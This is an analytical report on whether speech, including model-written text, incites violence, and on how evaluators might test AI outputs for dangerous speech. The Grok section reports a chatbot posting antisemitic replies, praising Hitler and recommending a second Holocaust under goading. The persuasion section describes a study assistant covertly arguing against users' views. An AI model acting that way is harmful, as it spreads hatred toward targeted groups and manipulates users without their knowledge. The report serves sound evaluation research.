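The best evidence that speech can lead to violence without calling for it comes from a work of fiction, the 1915 American film *The Birth of a Nation*, which portrays Black men as predators and the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. Its distributors took it from town to town for almost five years, so different counties saw it at different times. In a study also titled *The Birth of a Nation*, Ang used old newspapers and trade magazines to establish when the film reached each county.

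A county was four times as likely to have a lynching in the month after the film arrived, and Ang found a similar jump in race riots. State-level records also show a rise in murders of minorities, but not of white people, in areas that screened the film. Distributors chose the route, so they could in principle have brought the film to places where tension was already rising. To check whether any popular film had the same effect, Ang looked at *Mickey*, a 1918 comedy, and found no such rise.

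Ang estimated the film's longer-term effect with a different method, based on which counties had a theatre in 1914. Counties without one often had nowhere to show the film, and the theatres could not have been built to show it because it did not yet exist. Among counties where having a theatre decided whether the film came, a screening raised the chance of a local Klan chapter in the 1920s by more than 60 percentage points. Theatres did not predict Klan chapters in Kansas, where the governor banned the film, and neither did theatres built after the tour ended. This suggests that the result was not due to some other difference between counties with and without theatres.

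The theatre method supports only the finding about the Klan. The finding about lynchings and riots rests on the timing of the tour, and the fourfold increase was from a low base, since such violence was rare in any one county in any one month. Still, the film contained no instruction to attack anyone, so a test that looked only for explicit calls to violence would have passed it.

### Facebook outages in Germany

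Social media makes it easier to observe what people say, but harder to tell whether posts cause attacks or attacks cause posts. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, Müller and Schwarz (2019) studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. They counted how many posts on the Facebook page of the far-right party AfD mentioned refugees each week. In weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in towns where a larger share of people used the page.

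That pattern could have arisen from users reacting to attacks. To test this, Müller and Schwarz looked at eight weeks with major nationwide Facebook outages. If attacks were driving the posts, an outage should reduce the posts but not affect the attacks. Instead, attacks were about 40% lower in those weeks, and the extra rise in towns with many AfD users essentially disappeared. They found a similar pattern in 313 severe internet outages in individual towns, with attacks about 70% lower.

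The outages therefore suggest that social media helped to spread the violence, though Müller and Schwarz do not claim that it creates hatred "out of thin air". Eight weeks is a small sample. When they assigned the Facebook outages to random weeks 500 times, about one attempt in 20 gave a result as strong as the real one. Two-thirds of the incidents were damage to property. The researchers also counted every post containing the German word for "refugee", hateful or not, so their results cannot show which kinds of post are dangerous.

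An outage also cuts off everything at once, including arguments against refugees, news of where a crowd is gathering, and posts showing users that thousands of other people agree with them. These could contribute to violence in quite different ways.

### Persuasion, coordination and permission

*Persuasion* changes what people believe or want. For example, a listener who has always got on with his Velmari neighbours hears that they are storing weapons, believes it and decides he has to strike first. Yanagizawa-Drott found some evidence of persuasion in Rwanda, where RTLM had less effect in places with more primary education, perhaps because people there could also read less extreme newspapers. But persuasion often works best on people who already half agree. Danning cites research by Adena and colleagues, who found that Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in places with a history of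 antisemitism and reduced them where antisemitism had been weak.

*Coordination* changes what people expect others to do. Many people who would never attack alone would join a crowd of two hundred, and those who hear a broadcast know that others have heard it too. In Rwanda, militia violence rose sharply only once a large share of a village had reception, which would fit with people waiting for enough others to join. However, the estimates at each level of reception are imprecise, and Yanagizawa-Drott could not separate coordination from the spread of information between neighbours. Lynchings and Klan chapters also require groups, so Ang thinks coordination was part of the film's effect.

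*Permission* is the signal that violence will go unpunished or that others will approve of it. It can lead someone to take part in violence even if their beliefs have not changed. RTLM made it clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsi or taking their property, and it also threatened Hutu who refused to take part. Some perpetrators Straus interviewed described the broadcasts as a sign of who held power and what the authorities wanted.

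More recent evidence for permission comes from Germany. Sardoschau and Casanueva-Artís (2026), in *Right-Wing Protest and Hate Crimes*, studied the anti-Islam movement PEGIDA, which scheduled its Monday marches well in advance. Good weather brought larger crowds and more media coverage, and raised the probability of a hate crime in the following days by 8.6 percentage points. The increase came mainly from known extremists acting alone, not from crowds at the marches. A large march may have convinced these men that many people were on their side, which would explain the pattern better than the organisation of group attacks or the conversion of moderates. This is an interpretation, because the study did not measure what the offenders thought.

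The mechanisms differ in how much they depend on the wording of a text. A model can supply a persuasive argument. It can also write "the authorities will protect you", but those words give little permission unless the speaker seems to represent the authorities. Similarly, a call to gather at the bridge coordinates nobody unless many people hear it. If the militia spokesman reads the Velmari announcement on the valley's main station, he adds apparent authority and a large audience. An anonymous leaflet with the same words would have to rely mostly on persuasion.

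### How far do language models move people?

Experiments on model-written persuasion became much larger and more realistic in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly involve ordinary political questions and people in peaceful democracies.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 that assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign video or do neither. One chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower in-state tuition at state colleges. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) went beyond opinions and tested whether people in Britain would sign a real petition with their name and email address after a conversation of about seven minutes.

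People in these experiments are paid for their attention, so their responses are a poor guide to everyday life. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore gave 3,160 Americans a general-purpose assistant to use as they liked for eight weeks. For some, the assistant covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

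| Experiment | Exposure | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Chatbot conversation on immigration | +20 in support |
| Chen and colleagues | Campaign video of 30–60 seconds on immigration | +14 in support |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | +21 towards the side argued |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | +1, not distinguishable from zero |
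| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation about a petition, in two studies | +13 and +20 in signing |

The chatbot did better than the campaign video, but a conversation takes more time and effort than watching a short clip, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the effects of direct conversation are large. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that a model also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to give to charity.

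The hidden assistant failed largely because it seldom had a chance to argue. Although the researchers chose a topic that touches on jobs, money and AI, and later added features to steer users towards economics, 40% of the people assigned to it never saw basic income mentioned. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, Velez and colleagues found a small shift, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. These findings are fairly reassuring about a chatbot that tries to turn its users against a minority in passing, but less so about people who already spend hours discussing that minority with a chatbot, since they raise the subject themselves.

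Hackenburg and colleagues' results are the most relevant to incitement. Across different models and styles of argument, the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most people to sign. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to act. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. In Rwanda and Germany, too, speech seems to have had much of its effect on people who were already sympathetic. An evaluation that measured only how far a text changes the average reader's opinion could therefore miss its effect on already sympathetic readers, who matter most.

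### From opinion to killing

Changing an opinion is a much smaller step than taking part in killing. Answering a survey question differently takes no effort, and signing a petition takes a minute and an email address. Someone who joins a massacre risks injury or punishment and has to overcome a strong aversion to hurting people, often neighbours. If opinions do not even predict signatures, a 20-point shift in opinion on tuition fees is almost no evidence of how many people a model could move to violence. People may also take part without being persuaded. The perpetrators Straus surveyed gave reasons such as intimidation, obedience, fear, revenge and the hope of looting, and a man who kills because a militia threatens him does not have to believe what he heard on the radio.

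None of these studies shows that model-written text has made anyone more likely to attack a member of another group, or to tolerate such an attack. The persuasion experiments did not measure violence or support for it, and their participants did not live in places where ethnic conflict was imminent. The experiments also tested conversations, while a militia needs speeches and leaflets. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of 24 models that used single messages, but its newest models dated from 2024. Researchers could not ethically run the experiment that would fill the most important gap, because they would have to expose a volatile audience to incitement and count the attacks.

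The case for concern is therefore inferred from human-written broadcasts, which increased violence in Rwanda. A model can write similar text, and listeners in the valley could not tell who or what wrote the Velmari announcement, so the same words from the same speaker on the same station should have the same effect. But RTLM had plenty of willing writers. A model adds danger only to the extent that it gives the militia spokesman something he could not easily have produced himself, such as a more convincing text, a version in a language he doesn't speak, or separate versions for a hundred villages. None of these studies measured how much danger a model adds in this way.

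## Is dehumanizing language a reliable warning sign?

Researchers cannot test a text on a volatile audience to measure its effect, so an evaluation has to look for features that tend to come before violence. The best known is comparing people to vermin, which is a poor warning sign by itself. Such comparisons appear in the propaganda behind several genocides, but a speech can prepare people for a massacre without them, and people describe many groups as less than human without going on to attack them.

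Benesch noticed in the early 2000s that political leaders in very different countries had used similar rhetoric in the months and years before major violence. The Dangerous Speech Project calls these recurring themes *hallmarks* and lists five, though it expects the list to grow. Every example of dangerous speech it has found contains at least one. But most speech containing a hallmark may not be dangerous, and the project says that a hallmark alone does not make a message dangerous.

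### The five hallmarks

*Dehumanization* describes people as something other or less than human, so that an audience feels less obligation to them. Comparing people to vermin or an infection can also suggest eliminating all of them, since that is the usual response to either. The Khmer Rouge, who killed more than a million Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, called their enemies "microbes" and had a slogan that "what is infected must be cut". Dehumanization can also make people seem stronger than humans, as when Japanese propaganda in the Second World War portrayed Allied leaders as demons.

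*Accusation in a mirror* means accusing the future victims of planning the violence that the speaker's own side hopes to commit. The term comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in the Rwandan town of Butare after the genocide. Dehumanization makes violence seem acceptable, while this accusation makes it seem like necessary self-defence. In November 1992, 17 months before the genocide, the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies wanted only to exterminate them. A Rwandan court later sentenced him to life in prison. The warning about the Velmari works the same way. Brown points out in *Defusing Hate*, a guide to preventing such violence, that a false rumour of an attack can be dangerous even if nobody intends it to cause violence.

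A *threat to the group's purity or integrity* is a claim that outsiders will irreparably damage the group. During the attacks after Kenya's December 2007 election, some Kalenjin called Kikuyu people *madoadoa*, or spots, that had to be removed. The threat doesn't have to be physical. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, believed that Europe was committing "cultural suicide".

*Alleged attacks on women and girls* appeal to the widespread expectation that men will protect them, by killing an attacker if necessary. In Tulsa, Oklahoma, in 1921, white mobs destroyed the homes of Black residents after a report that Black men had assaulted white women. *The Birth of a Nation*, the film that Ang linked to lynchings, shows a white woman jumping to her death to escape a Black man who is trying to rape her.

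*Questioning loyalty* targets moderates in the speaker's own group. In December 1990 the newspaper *Kangura* published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called Hutu traitors if they had romantic or business relationships with Tutsi. Moderates are the most likely to object to violence or shelter its victims, so frightening them makes violence easier to carry out. During the genocide, Hutu killers also murdered other Hutu for helping Tutsi or appearing to want to.

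### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

The usual theory is that dehumanization weakens people's inhibitions against hurting other human beings. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argue that this is true of only some violence. A perpetrator of *instrumental* violence hurts the victim to get something else, without particularly wanting to hurt them, while a perpetrator of *moral* violence thinks the victim deserves it. The paper defines dehumanization narrowly, as failing to see that someone can think, plan, feel pain and have emotions such as love or anger.

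In their first two experiments, Americans rated how much they approved of various harmful practices and how much of this mental life they thought the victims had. The table gives the correlation between the two ratings. A negative number means people who saw less mental life in the victims tended to approve more of harming them.

| Participants | Instrumental violence | Moral violence |
|---|---|---|
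| 187 | Sweatshops and animal experiments: −0.39 | Executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers: −0.01 |
| 101 | Drone strikes that kill Iraqi civilians: −0.34 | Drone strikes that kill ISIS terrorists: 0.11, not distinguishable from zero |

To test whether dehumanizing a victim makes people more willing to hurt him, researchers asked 363 people to imagine breaking a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read about John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. Others read only about "a man". On a seven-point scale, willingness to break his thumb for money averaged 4.64 for the anonymous man and 3.90 for John. Willingness to do it as punishment was almost the same in both cases, at 4.04 and 4.13.

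Two more experiments tested the reverse effect. People who imagined pricking a stranger's finger for $10 came to see the stranger as less human, while people who imagined doing it to punish someone evil did not. If the evil stranger was asleep, they saw him as having more of a mind. Rai and colleagues' explanation is that punishment only makes sense if the victim can suffer and understand why.

The evidence for this distinction is reasonable but not conclusive. The thumb experiment tested whether the description mattered more for money than for punishment, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.086, above the usual cutoff of 0.05). FORRT, an academic network that tracks replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, and records it as successful.

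A bigger problem for test design is that the "dehumanizing" text only left out the man's name and personality, and didn't call him a rat or any other animal. Other psychologists objected that the definition was too narrow, and Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered in *Reply to Fincher et al* that its precision was a strength. They had already accepted in the original paper that animal comparisons may not only deny that people have minds but also make them seem savage or contaminating.

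Massacres involve both kinds of violence. A man may join in to take his neighbour's cattle, or because he believes the neighbour was about to kill his children and thinks he is doing right. Rai and colleagues suggest that when Nazis compared Jews to rats, they may have mainly reduced the German public's sympathy for Jews, rather than increased Nazi officials' hatred of them. None of their experiments tested this, but reducing sympathy is one way that speech could lead people to condone violence, which Benesch's definition includes.

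### Do perpetrators see their victims as less than human?

The psychologist Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, questions whether dehumanization explains atrocities at all. Her challenges are:

1. People also compare their own side to animals. Propagandists called Tutsi snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag.
2. Propaganda uses many insults that only make sense for humans. A Nazi text of 1939 called Jews parasites and worms, but also swindlers and thieves.
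3. Associating a group with an animal is different from thinking they are alike. A laboratory rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without trying to eat the square.
4. Propagandists credit their targets with plenty of mental life, such as cunning and malice.
5. Standard measures of "humanness" lean towards good qualities such as warmth and civility. They neglect spite and disloyalty, which are just as human.
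6. People often attack a group because of its supposed human qualities. Lynch mobs claimed to be punishing the guilty, and torturers humiliate their victims, which would be pointless with rats.
7. Seeing something as less than human often leads to no harm, as with babies and pets.

Over explains animal names as one kind of slur among many. Calling people enemies marks them as a threat, while calling them lice also implies that they are dirty, low in status and all the same. Calling a minority dolphins would be odd but not very offensive, even though dolphins aren't human either.

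The paper drew four published replies, most of which defended the theory. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, argue that Over attacks an exaggerated version of it. In their view, the theory requires only that victims seem *similar* to animals, so it is consistent with a propagandist calling the same people both thieves and worms. They also object that her argument is hard to disprove if even calling people rats counts as evidence that the speaker sees them as human. But they concede that researchers had assumed, without testing, that people will care about someone if they recognise a human mind in them.

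In *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021) say that Harriet Over is criticizing a "straw man". They see dehumanization as a matter of degree, and argue that an animal metaphor goes beyond an ordinary insult by implying that its targets do not deserve humane treatment.

In her response, *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2020), Over asks the theory's defenders what evidence would prove them wrong. She proposes that researchers count both the animal comparisons and the terms that fit only humans in Nazi propaganda and Rwandan broadcasts, because scholars have so far mostly collected the animal comparisons. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) supports her explanation of why such insults do damage, attributing the harm to how undesirable the insults make their targets seem.

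Much of this dispute is about how perpetrators think, which an evaluation of texts doesn't have to settle. Over herself calls comparisons to rats and lice "undoubtedly dangerous". But if she is right about why they are dangerous, a test should give "traitors" and "plotters" as much weight as "lice".

Her response also contains a good reason to doubt that dehumanization is a reliable warning sign. Studies have reported dehumanization of cyclists, artists, doctors and people with unusually wide faces, none of whom seem likely targets of mass violence. Similarly, *A linguistic analysis of dehumanization toward substance use across three decades of news articles* links dehumanization of people who use drugs to stigma and poor health, which are serious harms but not mass violence.

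### Nazi propaganda before and during the Holocaust

In *Dehumanization and mass violence*, Landry, Orr and Mere (2022) looked for dehumanization in Nazi propaganda. They took 140 items from an archive of Nazi speeches, posters, pamphlets and other material in English translation, dating from November 1927 to April 1945, and extracted the 57,011 words that referred to Jews. They then used software to count words for mental states, including those related to *agency*, such as "plan" and "think", and those related to *experience*, such as "hurt" and "enjoy".

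They dated the start of the Holocaust to July 1941, when German forces turned to killing Jewish civilians indiscriminately, and fitted this equation to the monthly figures:

share of mental-state words = b₀ + b₁ × (months since 1927) + b₂ × (1 from July 1941, 0 before) + b₃ × (months since July 1941) + error

Here b₁ is the trend before the Holocaust, b₂ is any sudden jump when it began, and b₃ is the change in trend afterwards.

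Experience words about Jews declined before July 1941 (p = 0.032), which fits the theory that propagandists increasingly denied that Jews could feel. These words became more common in passages from the same documents that were not about Jews, so the decline was not a general change in style. Agency words about Jews showed no clear trend before July 1941 and then jumped. Words such as "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" became more common after that date. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propaganda had shifted to *demonization*, presenting Jews as clever and purposeful but morally subhuman. Words for threats were also more common after July 1941.

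The jump in agency words is weaker evidence than it looks, because a jump of almost the same size appeared in the passages that were not about Jews. Only the later trend differed between the two kinds of text. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and before July 1941, fewer than one in five did. One person selected all the passages, and Landry and colleagues did not correct for running many statistical tests. They call the results suggestive.

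Even if the findings hold, they come from one genocide, and the researchers knew when it began. Testing whether a fall in experience words warns of mass violence would require running the same count on hostile propaganda that no massacre followed. The count also leaves out much of what people usually mean by dehumanizing language, such as "rat" and "louse", because it covers only words for mental states. A test that tracked only the denial of a mind could have rated the propaganda as less dehumanizing when the mass killing began.

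### How software detects dehumanizing language

Counting words from a list, as Landry and colleagues did, is the simplest method. It takes few resources and anyone can check it, but it ignores context. *Assessing Violence Risk among Far-Right Extremists* describes a search of extremists' online messages for terms that its researchers had linked to violence by comparing attackers' manifestos. They included misspellings and different grammatical forms to miss as little as possible, and then had to sort through "a very high number of false positives" by hand.

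Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky took a more sophisticated approach in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (2020). They broke dehumanization into parts that software could measure, including negative descriptions of a group, denial of its agency, moral disgust and comparison to vermin. For the vermin part they used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a long list of numbers, or vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar ways get similar vectors. The software compares the vector *g* for a group's name with a vector *v* that combines words such as "rats" and "cockroaches":

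similarity = (g · v) ÷ (|g| × |v|)

"A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization" compares the contexts in which writers use a group's name with those in which they use words for vermin. A result near 1 means the contexts are very similar, even if nobody ever writes "these people are rats". The paper found that three decades of *New York Times* coverage of LGBTQ people became more humanizing overall, but the word "homosexual" kept more dehumanizing associations than "gay". The vermin measure needs a large body of text, such as a year of a newspaper, to produce one number, so it can show that a country's press is changing but can't score a single speech.

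Large language models can score one text at a time because they take account of how a word is used in its sentence. *When People are Floods* (2025) used them to find dehumanizing metaphors in about 400,000 American tweets on immigration. It covered seven concepts, including water and vermin, and combined evidence from individual words with evidence from the whole tweet. This method can detect a tweet that treats migrants as a flood even if the word "flood" never appears. Conservatives tended to use such metaphors more than liberals, although the gap varied a good deal between concepts. The study did not measure whether anyone became more willing to attack immigrants.

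A judge model can work from a written definition without a word list, but its verdicts still depend on what that definition includes. Even a judge that understood every metaphor could correctly apply the template in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* and still not flag the calm warning about the Velmari.

### What a search for animal and disease words would miss

Suppose a tester in the invented valley searches for animal and disease words in a model's outputs.

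| Output | What makes it potentially dangerous | Would the search find it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article comparing Velmari families to an infestation | Dehumanization | Yes |
| The radio warning that the Velmari will attack | Accusation in a mirror | No |
| A leaflet claiming that mixed marriages will destroy the nation | Threat to purity | Only if it uses a word such as "infect" |
| A rumour that Velmari men are following schoolgirls | Alleged attack on girls | No |
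| A list of shopkeepers who still serve Velmari customers | Questioning loyalty | No |
| An appeal to finish the work, using the valley's farming term for killing | Coded call to violence | No |
| A song praising the valley's sons for their courage last year | Praise of the in-group | No |

The search misses most of the fear-based messages, which make violence seem like a duty. If Rai and colleagues are right that dehumanization does little to drive violence people see as deserved, the search is especially weak where listeners believe they are defending their families or punishing a crime. It would also miss stories about past wrongs. *The (moral) language of hate* lists reminders of old conflicts, claims of victimhood and calls for revenge among the ways propaganda can build support for violence.

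Coded language is harder to find because the words are ordinary. During Kenya's post-election violence, radio broadcasts urged Kalenjin listeners to "clear the weeds", meaning the Kikuyu. Adding "weeds" to the list would also flag gardening advice, and euphemisms such as "cleansing" and "defense" present the same problem. In an essay for the Mississippi Free Press, the psychologist H. Colleen Sinclair notes that direct commands to commit violence are rare even in the speeches and propaganda that precede it. The Dangerous Speech Project has found that meaning tends to be clearest just before violence breaks out, while speech from months or years earlier is often ambiguous or coded. A word list would therefore be least reliable early on, when there is still time to prevent the violence.

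Praise of the in-group may be the hardest warning sign to detect. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that some dangerous speech never refers to the target group and instead praises members of the speaker's own group as virtuous, for example for expressing hatred of that group. It also describes "kinship talk", which tells listeners that they are one family, bound by blood. Such talk is harmless on its own but can strengthen other messages.

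The song about the valley's sons contains no insult, no threat and no mention of the Velmari. A longer word list would not help detect the danger, and neither would a judge model that had only the lyrics. A rater would have to know what the valley's sons did last year.

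## Can an output be judged without knowing who will say it, to whom and where?

An output can be judged only provisionally until its speaker, audience and setting are known. The song about the valley's sons is an extreme case of a problem that Benesch thinks every text has. In a chapter of *Challenges and Perspectives of Hate Speech Research* (2023), edited by Strippel, Paasch-Colberg and colleagues, Benesch defines dangerousness as the capacity of speech "as disseminated" to inspire violence. This capacity depends on the speaker, audience, context and medium as well as the message. The Dangerous Speech Project states more bluntly in *What is Dangerous Speech?* that no aspect of the content is enough to identify dangerous speech.

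An evaluator usually has only the message. A court applying the Rabat test can consider the speaker and the context because it is judging a speech that somebody has already given. An evaluator collects a model's text before anyone has broadcast it, so there may be no speaker or audience yet.

### Speaker, audience, context and medium

A message is more dangerous when its *speaker* has influence over the audience. Influence can come from public office, religious standing, charisma or control of things the audience needs, and a trusted friend may have as much of it as a politician. When a model ghostwrites a speech, the influence comes from whoever delivers it, not from the model.

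The Dangerous Speech Project uses the term "second speaker" for someone who makes a message dangerous by passing on or distorting another person's content. In 2017 a video clip of a staged child kidnapping spread through India on WhatsApp. It came from a Pakistani charity's film about child abduction, in which the child came home safely. Someone had cut the ending and added a false claim that kidnappers were at work in India. Mobs killed 33 people there between January 2017 and July 2018 as many such rumours circulated. The charity's good intentions did not make the altered clip safer, and an educational purpose would not make a leaflet that a model wrote for a history lesson safer if someone else passed it on or altered it.

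Some dangerous messages have no known speaker. An unsigned leaflet can still persuade an audience that is ready to believe it, and anonymity sometimes adds to a speaker's influence. A model also makes it easy to write as someone else. The militia spokesman, for example, could ask for the Velmari announcement in the voice of the valley's council of elders. A rater can tell from the text whose voice it uses, but not whether listeners would believe that the elders wrote it.

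A message is dangerous only if its *audience* is susceptible, and fear, economic hardship, unresolved trauma and a habit of obeying authority can all make people more susceptible. Most messages reach a mixture of people, so the Dangerous Speech Project tries to predict the effect on those most likely to commit violence. A tester often cannot say who those people would be, because the same output could go to a classroom or a militia camp.

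A model can also write a separate version of a message for each audience. Someone who prints a single leaflet for the whole country has to choose arguments that will work reasonably well on everyone. With a model, the militia could have one version for farmers who lost land, another for parents and a third for former soldiers, with almost no extra effort. An evaluator who scored one version would learn little about the whole set, since each version might look mild to a rater outside the group it was written for.

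*Context* covers the social and historical setting, such as past violence between the groups, competition for land or water, and laws that single out a minority. In Pakistan, where the law treats the beliefs of the Ahmadi minority as blasphemous, speech against Ahmadis is more dangerous because people have seen that the state will not protect Ahmadis. Context can change after a model has written a text, so a warning about the Velmari that everyone ignores in March may set off violence in September if there has been a shooting in August.

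Earlier messages are part of the context too. Benesch quotes a witness at the Rwanda tribunal who compared RTLM's broadcasts to spreading petrol through the country "little by little". If danger accumulates like this, scoring each text separately will understate their combined danger.

The *medium* affects how many people a message reaches, how often they hear it and how much they trust it. Facebook became very influential in Myanmar partly because many people had few other sources they trusted. Language matters too. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard a message in English or Kiswahili with their heads, but one in their mother tongue with their hearts. A model that writes fluently in a local language may therefore make a speaker's message more moving as well as easier to write.

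A tester who sees only a private chat can't know whether the user will paste the reply into a public post. If the reply stays in the chat, this seems to be the safest medium, because only one person reads it. That person also gets no sign that their neighbours have heard the same thing, so the reply does little to help people coordinate.

### Grok's posts in July 2025

When Grok posted antisemitic replies on X, the model was the speaker, and everyone could see its audience and medium. According to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), xAI changed Grok's public instructions over the weekend of 4 July to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. By Tuesday 8 July, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler".

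NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an apparently unrelated account, and accused its owner of celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It then pointed out the account's Jewish-sounding surname. When a user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with Jews, Grok named Hitler and praised his decisiveness. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Grok stopped giving text answers that afternoon, and many of the posts were later deleted.

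xAI published its explanation a few days later, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it at length. An update late on 7 July had accidentally brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company ran *ablations*, experiments that take out parts of a system to see what each one does, and blamed three instructions. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok reinforced whatever leanings users had already shown, including hate speech in the same thread.

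This is xAI's own account of its failure. NPR had traced the behaviour to the weekend's instruction about political incorrectness, which xAI removed on the Tuesday. That instruction and the change xAI blamed may both have contributed. Engadget reports that Grok made some Nazi references without being prompted, which mirroring does not easily explain.

By Benesch's criteria, at least some of the posts look dangerous. Presenting Hitler as the answer to a supposed Jewish problem is inflammatory, and some of the readers were neo-Nazis. Grok's influence as a speaker is less clear. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million posts from conversations involving Grok and found that users often asked it to settle political arguments, as if it were a neutral authority. But its replies got fewer likes and answers than people's replies in the same threads. None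 of the accounts of the July incident reports that the posts led to violence.

For a tester, the most important part of xAI's explanation is that the thread affected what Grok wrote. People in a hateful thread are among the first to read the reply, so a model that mirrors the thread will be most inflammatory where its audience is most receptive. A tester who sent Grok a polite question with no thread attached might have found nothing wrong. Testers therefore have to include context in the model's prompt as well as in the rater's instructions.

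### Toxicity as an event

Many researchers already give a classifier the preceding comments or some facts about the speaker. Berezin and colleagues object that this still assumes the text has one correct label and only uses the context to guess it better. They treat harm as a property of the whole event. If someone sends an obscene insult in Chinese to a person who cannot read Chinese, they would score the event as low in toxicity because the insult causes that person no distress, but they would consider the same message toxic if a Chinese speaker read it.

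Their measure gives each audience *a* a score from 0 to 1 for the breach of norms it perceives (ν) and another for its stress (σ). A function *g* combines them:

toxicity for audience *a* = g(ν, σ), where g(0, σ) = 0 and g(ν, 0) = 0

The result is zero if either ν or σ is zero, and it never falls when one of them rises. Multiplying the two or taking the smaller would meet these conditions. For a whole population, they suggest averaging the scores of its audiences, with weights.

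Suppose that 5% of the radio announcement's listeners are Velmari, for whom ν and σ are both 0.9, and that the other 95% find little wrong with it, with ν at 0.1 and σ at 0.2. The product of ν and σ is 0.81 for the Velmari and 0.02 for everyone else. The weighted average is about 0.06, so a broadcast that might start a massacre would score close to zero. Berezin and colleagues allow extra weight for people whom a message targets, which would raise the score, but it would then measure the Velmari's distress rather than the chance that their neighbours attack them.

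The equation's form suits incitement better than the quantities in it do. A tester could replace ν and σ with the two elements Benesch considers essential, inflammatory content and a susceptible audience. The tester could also take the highest score among the audiences instead of the average, because Benesch focuses on the people most likely to commit violence.

*Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* is a position paper and doesn't prescribe how to measure either ingredient. For an evaluator, it is most useful on missing information. Berezin and colleagues argue that a text-only detector assumes an average context without stating it. If the real audience is unknown, they say, the choice of audience is a modelling decision that the system has to declare. Where too little is known, they say the system should report uncertainty, abstain or pass the case to a person.

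### Four ways to handle missing context

Evaluators can score the text alone, specify a context, assume the worst plausible context, or weight possible contexts by how people use the model. The table gives invented danger scores, from 0 to 10, for the radio warning about the Velmari and for an accurate news report of a bombing by a Velmari gunman, each in three settings.

| Setting | Share of uses | Radio warning | News report |
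|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| National news site | 9.9% | 4 | 1 |
| Militia's radio station | 0.1% | 9 | 6 |

**Scoring the text alone** takes little work, is easy to repeat, and focuses on what the model produced. But a rater who isn't given a context has to imagine one. Someone who pictures the news site would give the warning a 4, while a colleague who pictures the militia would give it a 9, and no one could tell from the scores why they differ.

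Software applies the same hidden assumption about context every time, which makes it more consistent but not more accurate. Migliarini and colleagues ran Grok's replies through the toxicity classifier Detoxify, which flagged 366 of them (0.09%), mostly for obscenity and insults. It flagged none as threats or identity attacks, although the posts ran from March to early October 2025 and so covered the July incident. The researchers note that X may have removed the worst replies before they could collect them, and they also sampled fewer conversations in July. Even so, a text-only classifier could easily miss a knowing remark about someone's surname, which can be antisemitic without containing a slur or a threat.

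Specifying the speaker, audience and setting in a test makes raters judge the same situation. It also provides information that people monitoring real speech often lack. Before Kenya's 2013 election, a project called Umati had coders rate a speaker's influence from 1 to 3, but the rating was of limited use for online posts because the speaker was often unknown.

The weakness is that the score holds only for the situation the tester invented. A 9 for the warning on the militia's station does not measure how often a militia would ask for it. The description can also bias raters, because someone who has just read about armed men and last year's killings may see a signal in a weather forecast. A paragraph of background also cannot include everything a resident of the valley would know.

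**Assuming the worst plausible context** is the cautious choice, because a developer cannot recall a text once a user has copied it, and second speakers can repeat it anywhere. But the news report scores 6 on this approach, because a militia could read it out to justify revenge. The charity's film about kidnapping would also have failed. Benesch advises considering the most susceptible people in the audience a message reaches, and this approach goes further by considering the most dangerous audience anyone can think of. Two careful testers could also disagree widely about which contexts are plausible.

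**Weighting contexts by use** comes closest to estimating how much harm a model is likely to do. Many safety tests leave this out, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that their scores often fail to predict how safe a system will be once people use it. The calculation is simple:

expected danger = sum over settings of (share of uses × danger in that setting)

For the warning, this gives about 0.1 × 4 plus 0.001 × 9, or about 0.4 out of 10. The news report gets 0.1. The militia's broadcast adds only 0.009 to the warning's score, although it is the reason for running the test. If fighting broke out and the militia's share of uses rose to 10% at the expense of classrooms, the warning's score would more than triple without any change in the model.

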